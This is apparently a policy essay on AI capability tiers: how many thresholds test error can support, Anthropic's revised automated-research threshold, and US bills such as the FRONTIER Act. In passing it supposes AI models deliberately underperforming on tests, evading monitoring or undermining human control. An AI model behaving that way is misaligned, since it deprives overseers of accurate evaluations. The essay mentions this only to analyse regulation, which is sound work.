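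The size of the jump in obligation does not seem to explain the different outcomes. OpenAI faced a larger jump at Critical than Anthropic did at ASL-3, and still had no safeguards ready. Anthropic also faced a larger jump at ASL-4, and removed it. ASL-3 differed from both cases because Anthropic had described the safeguards in detail, could afford them, and expected to need them soon. Three cases at two companies can't settle the matter, but they suggest that knowing what to build matters at least as much as facing a penalty for not building it.

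A large jump in obligations can also lead companies to prepare in the wrong way. The car manufacturers responded to the fuel tax by trying to cross the nearest tax threshold rather than making the changes that would save the most fuel. An AI company under similar pressure might work on arguing that its model is below the threshold instead of on the safeguards it would need above it.

A rule could keep the deadline and reduce the surprise by requiring a company to write and test the next tier's safeguards before it trains a model that is likely to need them. OpenAI could then have tested its isolated environments on Sol, months before it needed them for Astra. The rule would be much harder to follow when nobody yet knows how to build the safeguards, such as protection against the most capable states. The company would then have to wait or change the rule.

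## How many tiers can the evidence support?

For most dangers, today's tests can support two or three tiers. In a simple model with test errors of a plausible size, the first threshold between tiers provides about four-fifths of the benefit of seven. Beyond three or four tiers, extra thresholds mainly place more models in the wrong tier. Even one threshold can be hard to set. Anthropic redrafted its threshold for automated research twice in under five months, and the best estimates still fell almost exactly on it.

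### Finer steps than the measurements

Capability tiers have false precision if ordinary test error, from small samples or weak elicitation, can easily move a model up or down a tier. A bathroom scale that displays grams but can be wrong by a kilogram has the same fault.

The best-known criticism of coarse rating scales concerns risk matrices, which are tables that combine ratings of how often something goes wrong and how bad it would be into a single rating such as "low" or "medium". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed the mathematics and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than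 chance.

Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A leak with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has a risk of 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, but the matrix rates it low because both values are low. Another leak, with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15, has a risk of only 0.09, but the matrix rates it medium because one value is high. The smaller risk therefore gets the higher rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) shows the same inversion with Cox's example of fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. Careful design can prevent some of these inversions. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the conditions under which a matrix's ranking agrees with the numerical one.

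This inversion comes from combining two coarse ratings, so it mostly doesn't apply to capability tiers. Within one area, such as cybersecurity, tiers sort models by a single ability, and with perfect tests they would never put a weaker model above a stronger one. The problem can return when a company combines scores, as NVIDIA does by using the highest of several. A product with a single 4 then outranks one that scores 3 on everything, even if the second is more dangerous.

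Two of Cox's other criticisms also apply to capability tiers. OpenAI gives a model that barely reaches High the same label as one just short of Critical. Cox also notes that nobody can sort uncertain consequences into severity categories objectively, so two people may give the same risk opposite ratings. This could happen with Google DeepMind's "significant" and "severe" harm. But the paper doesn't settle how many tiers there should be, because that depends on how accurate the tests are.

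### A model of the trade-off

Suppose models' capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the assurance each model warrants equals its capability. A company tests every model, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of s. It divides the scale into k equal tiers and requires assurance equal to the tier's midpoint from every model in that tier. With four tiers, a model that scores 0.3 lands in the tier from 0.25 to 0.5, so the company requires assurance of 0.375.

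The mismatch is the difference between the assurance a model gets and the assurance it warrants. Squaring it makes large errors count for more. Ignoring effects at the ends of the scale, the mean squared mismatch is about

1/(12k²) + (1 − 1/k)s²

The first term is the rounding error. Even with perfect tests, models in a tier of width 1/k differ from its midpoint by a mean square of 1/(12k²). The second term is the error from inaccurate tests. Each of the k − 1 boundaries between tiers adds s²/k.

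For s = 0.15, the results are as follows. The last column assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.

| Tiers | Rounding | Test error | Total mismatch | Models in the wrong tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.032 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 34% |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 60% |

One tier means treating every model alike, and a single trigger creates two. Moving from one tier to two achieves 82% of the improvement that eight tiers would bring, and adding a third raises this to 95%. Going from four tiers to eight reduces the mismatch by only 0.001, while the share of models in the wrong tier rises from about a third to more than half. Readers would therefore think the eight labels told them more about each model, when the labels would usually be wrong.

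A trial like Heron's would give an s of roughly 0.15. The standard error of Heron's uplift was about 11.5 percentage points, so s would be 0.14 if the scale covered uplifts from 0 to 80 points. More accurate tests justify more tiers. An s of 0.05 may be closer to what good cybersecurity tests can achieve. At that level, the mismatch is 0.083 with one tier, 0.022 with two, 0.007 with four and 0.003 with eight, so even going from four tiers to eight halves it.

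With s = 0.3, the formula is no longer reliable because too many models are near the ends of the scale. A full calculation gives 0.059 for two tiers, 0.055 for four and 0.057 for eight, so adding lines beyond the first achieves almost nothing. The first line also does only about half as much good as it did at 0.15. Training compute measures capability only indirectly and may well have errors this large, so a law based on it would gain more from a better measure than from more lines.

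### Which assumptions matter

The effects at the ends are small when s is 0.15. Including them lowers the mismatch to 0.021 for four tiers and 0.019 for eight. In the model, the company also takes each score at face value. If it allowed for test error when it set each tier's requirements, for example by treating very high scores as partly luck, extra tiers would never make the mismatch worse, but they would still add little benefit.

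Other changes would matter more. Frontier models released at about the same time tend to have similar abilities. If most of them were near 0.7, a line at 0.25 would not separate them, and a line at 0.7 would put many of them in the wrong tier. The position of the lines would then matter more than their number. If the warranted assurance jumped at some level of ability instead of rising steadily, one line at that level could work nearly as well as several.

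In the model, too much assurance is as bad as too little, which is wrong for biological weapons. But that is a reason to lower a threshold, as a safety buffer does, rather than add another. The model also leaves out the work of writing safeguards for each tier and arguing over which AI models belong in it. Counting that work would favour fewer tiers. Finally, the model assumes errors average out. If AI models deliberately did badly on tests, the company would place too many of them too low, however many tiers it had.

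### Anthropic's three versions of one line

People have to agree on what a capability threshold means before they can measure whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has found this difficult with its threshold for automated research, which is meant to mark the point at which AI greatly speeds up its own development.

In February 2026 Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic explained in April that it meant the pace. The two differ because twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress. If progress grew with the square root of effort, doubling productivity would speed up progress by only 41%.

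Anthropic also added a footnote in April to explain what doubling the pace means. Suppose that in a normal year the company's compute use and the efficiency of its algorithms both triple, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81. Someone who simply doubled 9 would get 18, and would declare the threshold crossed when progress was only about 1.3 times the normal pace, since 18 is roughly 9 to the power of 1.3.

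The footnote's example also shows how demanding the threshold is. If compute still grew only threefold, reaching 81 would require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in a single year.

The April version set out two ways to meet the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the company observed or expected a doubling in the pace of progress that was plausibly due in large part to automation. The doubling was now measured against the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, instead of the 2018–2024 pace. Since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has also required the pace to be double the fastest sustained pace the company has seen without such help.

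The same company can cross the threshold when measured by one of the two changes but not the other. Suppose progress has always run at ninefold a year, and AI keeps it there when it would otherwise slow to threefold. A ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row, so the pace is double what it would be without AI but no faster than before.

| Version | What the pace must be double | Is the pace fast enough? |
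|---|---|---|
| February | The pace of 2018–2024 | No |
| April | The expected pace without significant help from AI | Yes |
| July | The expected pace without such help, and the fastest sustained pace without it | No |

Anthropic considered this kind of case in July, reasoning that if AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress might continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. This reasoning is sensible, and it brings the threshold closer to the danger Anthropic worries about. But the company also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and better tests could not have fixed that because the problem lay in the definition.

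### An estimate on the line

The measured acceleration was then almost exactly at the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic's August risk report put it at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

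METR's later study estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the estimate applies to "well specified tasks" and that METR's researchers believed AI itself accounted for much of the acceleration. Less clearly defined work may have sped up by a different amount.

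The answer also depends on which model the analyst thinks began the faster trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* looks at Claude models' scores on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. The choice between these two models could therefore put Anthropic just below the threshold or far above it.

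In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only the public version. Four days later Anthropic declared the threshold met, relying on what it expected from future models. Counting forecasts makes sense because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. But it also let the company settle the question with a judgement that outsiders can't check against published data.

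Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds. Earlier thresholds on the same scale would do little to help classify its models, because even with thresholds at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the normal pace of progress, METR's interval would cover all four tiers. Easier-to-measure thresholds are more promising. Anthropic's Risk Reports must already cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and its staff can check for such use without estimating the pace of progress. Such thresholds may become more valuable, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

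### What an imprecise tier is good for

People who use risk matrices often defend them by saying that the discussion they prompt is worth more than the rating. A similar defence of imprecise tiers is that a company can use a tier to decide what to prepare and to tell others what it is worried about, even if nobody can say exactly when a model enters that tier.

Anthropic's experience supports this. Its plan for the automated-research threshold included ambitious security research projects, which it had launched by April 2026, seven months before it declared the threshold met. The company didn't need to know whether the acceleration was 1.8 or 2.2 to start them. Writing down a number also gave outsiders something definite to question. METR could object that 1.97 was hardly different from 2, and investors could follow Anthropic's changing position from one stock-market filing to the next. On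 26 October the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

The defence is weaker when something important depends on the exact classification, as Anthropic's compulsory outside review does.

OpenAI's removal of its low and medium levels is a useful test of the defence. The two remaining thresholds create three tiers, counting everything below High as one. In the model above, going from four tiers to three raises the mismatch only from 0.022 to 0.024. In practice OpenAI probably lost even less control, because very little depended on the line between the two old levels.

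Before OpenAI removed the levels below High, readers could see a model move from low to medium and ask how close it was to high. Now every model below High looks alike to them. But a test result can be more informative than a label. Readers learn more from Astra's published score on a biology test, set beside OpenAI's warning score, than from the word "medium". Removing the levels was therefore reasonable, as long as OpenAI keeps publishing results for models below High. The case for keeping the medium level would have been strongest if reaching it had required OpenAI to do something, such as write and test the High safeguards.

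A company can have more stages for planning than for imposing obligations, since a mistake about a planning stage usually means only that some work starts early or late. Where obligations depend on a tier, the company can avoid most of the false precision by publishing the estimate and its margin of error next to the label. For Heron, the entry would be "tier 2, uplift 20 points, 95% interval −3 to 43". Cox similarly recommends using risk matrices only with careful explanations of the judgements built into them.

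## Should the law itself have several tiers?

No legislature in the United States appears close to passing a law with several capability tiers. Anthropic's 2026 proposal has a single trigger with heavier duties, and the leading bill in Congress has three tiers based on developer size. OpenAI has proposed a series of capability limits, but the measure it favours misses much of what makes models capable. Companies would find tiers set by law harder to loosen than their own. But someone would have to revise the legal tiers quickly, and courts would have to decide classifications that the evidence does not settle.

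### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026, mainly for the US federal government. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the rules cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the developers covered as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. The spending test would also cover well-funded start-ups with little revenue, which the state laws miss.

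Each of these companies would have to test its models for dangers involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. It would also have to publish regular risk reports, secure its whole development environment, and have an independent evaluator publish a review of its tests and reports. The government could "block or deter" the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

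This is a single trigger with a stronger set of duties. All the duties start at the same threshold, and none gets stricter when a model improves at biology or hacking. The power to block does depend on danger, but it adds only one condition with one consequence. Anthropic also suggests that policymakers could begin with "a lighter-touch approach" and adapt it as models advance and evaluators gain experience, which leaves every later change to the law to future negotiation.

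Earlier in the year, Anthropic set a goal of publishing a "regulatory ladder", meaning policies that become stricter as risks grow. None of the papers listed on its *Policy* page has that name. The Advanced AI Framework has no tiers of increasing strictness, though the company may think it meets the goal.

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill, which *Politico* obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The June framework required only a "significant" risk.

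The procedure is demanding too. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim concludes that the draft arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, partly because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending one.

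Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the language on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his explanation that the draft left out the company's ideas on pacing AI development because Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy. In November, Amodei included two such ideas among five principles for legislation: pacing the frontier, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

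### A bill with three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 with support from both parties, has tiers based on how much a developer earns and spends. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the duties for each tier, which include all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
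|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published framework that meets federal minimum requirements; a yearly compliance audit; registration; reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
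| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A developer has to pass both financial tests to move up a tier. A company that had spent $20 billion on a model but had not started selling it would therefore stay in the lowest tier. Anthropic's "either/or" test would prevent this.

Higher tiers mainly require more assurance. At the top, a verifier must judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, which goes beyond the compliance audits in Illinois. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats safeguards as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A more dangerous model therefore needs better safeguards or larger benefits, so the standard rises with danger even without capability tiers. But the test could allow large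 risks. A model that brings $200 billion in benefits a year would pass despite a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss is $100 billion a year.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model from a developer in any tier after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding.

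That leaves a gap for cases in between. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but it had kept the model in-house and was adding controls. The Secretary could hardly have called that an impending catastrophe. A tiered law would have imposed requirements on OpenAI at that point based on Astra's capabilities alone.

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it does not appear to have advanced since. Unless it passes first, it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Another House bill, from June, would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The state bills that CSIS compares set their thresholds mainly by compute, cost or revenue.

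### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed something much closer to a tiered system. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They say the limits should be "evolving", and that going past each successive threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

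Downes, who writes about education and technology, thinks this amounts to having no limits. That seems too harsh, because a limit that lifts only on proof does restrain a developer, as long as somebody else judges the proof. But the two principles don't specify who judges it, and "sufficient" has the same weakness here as in OpenAI's own framework.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

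loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its loss is (ln 2 + ln 8)/2, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in November. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training,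 but he sees three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

First, loss ignores what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
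| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89 without better safeguards, the agreement would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could shift its loss figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a cap on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Companies' figures are also not directly comparable, because each company measures loss using its own code. Only the slopes can be compared, so a common limit would first need a common test.

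Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger than loss does, but they have measurement problems that loss avoids. For example, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic has a wide interval.

### Who could move the lines, and how fast?

Companies can revise their own tiers within months, but Congress can take several years to act. Amodei (2026) argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in that time.

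The FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule. This protects smaller companies from an agency that might otherwise keep extending the law to more of them. But if a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the agency could not bring it under the law, whereas the European Commission could bring such a model under the EU's rules.

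The minimum requirements for company frameworks are more flexible. The Under Secretary would write them within 180 days of the law's passage and review them at least once a year. Each framework must identify the thresholds that the company uses to judge dangerous capabilities, so these requirements are the most likely way for the bill to produce public capability tiers. For example, the Under Secretary could require every framework to include a threshold for helping novices with known pathogens, and specify the evidence needed to show that a model has not reached it.

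### A disputed classification in court

When a tier has legal force, a company can challenge its classification. Suppose a statute put Heron's third tier at 40 percentage points of uplift and required 95% confidence, and Heron's trial gave an estimate of 20 points with an interval from −3 to 43. Whichever side had the burden of proof would lose, because the agency could not prove that Heron was above 40 and the company could not prove that it was below.

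The burden of proof can therefore matter more than where the line is drawn. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to justify an emergency order at an expedited hearing, and the developer can then go to court. Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court before it could block anything. OpenAI's principles would put the burden on the developer, as Britain's offshore rules do. The developer should probably carry the burden for a model that might help kill thousands of people, since the developer can run a larger trial. The case for putting the burden on the government is stronger when the order would withdraw a product that people have used safely for a year.

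Courts could instead use the ordinary civil standard and ask what is more likely than not. Taken at face value, Heron's trial implies a roughly 77% chance that the true uplift is between 10 and 40 points. A court would easily place Heron in the second tier on that basis, but it would be wrong in almost a quarter of such cases.

Even expert witnesses might disagree about what the evidence on automated AI research means. METR reported that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A judge would have to choose among those interpretations, perhaps in a closed hearing.

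The wording of the statute would affect how much judges decide. Since 2024, American courts have interpreted ambiguous statutes without deferring to the agency's reading. If Congress wrote "meaningful uplift" into a law, judges would eventually define it, but if Congress told an agency to set a figure, a court would mainly ask whether the agency had stayed within its instructions and explained its choice.

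### Who pays for the tests?

The cost of audits is a small problem for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second level of assurance might cost $1 million or more. A company must spend $10 billion to count as very large under the FRONTIER Act, and $1 million is about 0.01% of that.

Evaluators' independence is harder to secure. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A rule against payment by result does not prevent this, because a developer can still give the next contract to a less strict evaluator.

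Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also hire their own verifiers, but the verifiers would need a federal licence. A verifier would lose that licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, though the penalty may come only after something has gone wrong. An agency could go further by charging developers a fee and assigning their verifiers.

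Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to the developer's own testing and independent testing. Outside scrutiny would increase with risk, which makes this a tiered system of assurance. Governments would have to pay for at least some of the expertise, and Microsoft wants them to draw on what industry has already built.

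### Different tiers in different places

The EU and the American states already set different compute thresholds, and tiers would multiply such differences. If two governments each set four thresholds instead of one, they could disagree about where to put each of the four, and about the tests and safeguards required at each tier.

Congress could prevent this within the United States by overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have done so for three years. The July bill would bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk, and the sponsors' summary mentions no time limit. The bill would add a verifier and emergency orders, which California, New York and Illinois lack. But so far legislators have tried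 out new requirements in the states. Illinois, for example, made audits compulsory after California and New York had dropped them. If Congress set its tiers badly and overrode the states, no state could show that a better version works.

In June, Anthropic argued that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. That condition is sensible, although Anthropic's own draft bill arguably did not meet it.

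### Statute or agency?

Tiers written into a statute are public, and no official can quietly weaken them. They suit things that people can count, such as operations and dollars, much better than they suit capability. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and worries that talk of verifying and auditing such claims is premature. If Congress had enacted Anthropic's February 2026 definition of accelerated research, it would have had to pass two more acts by July to match the company's corrections.

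An agency could make those corrections, but it might also abuse its discretion or give in to political pressure. CSIS recounts that in June 2026 the federal government used an export-control directive to block people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The government acted without a public scale of danger that the company could contest. At the time, Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk. A company in that position has an understandable reason to want narrow agency powers and review by a judge, even if its draft bill went too far.

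Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. The FRONTIER Act divides the work better by having Congress set the developer tiers, the penalties and the limits on emergency orders, while the agency writes the requirements for frameworks and licenses the verifiers. Two changes would make it more useful for capability tiers. Congress could let the agency lower the compute threshold as well as raise it, perhaps while keeping a right to object. Congress could also decide in the statute who has to prove what when a classification is in doubt, since that choice can settle a case like Heron's and does not become outdated when tests improve.
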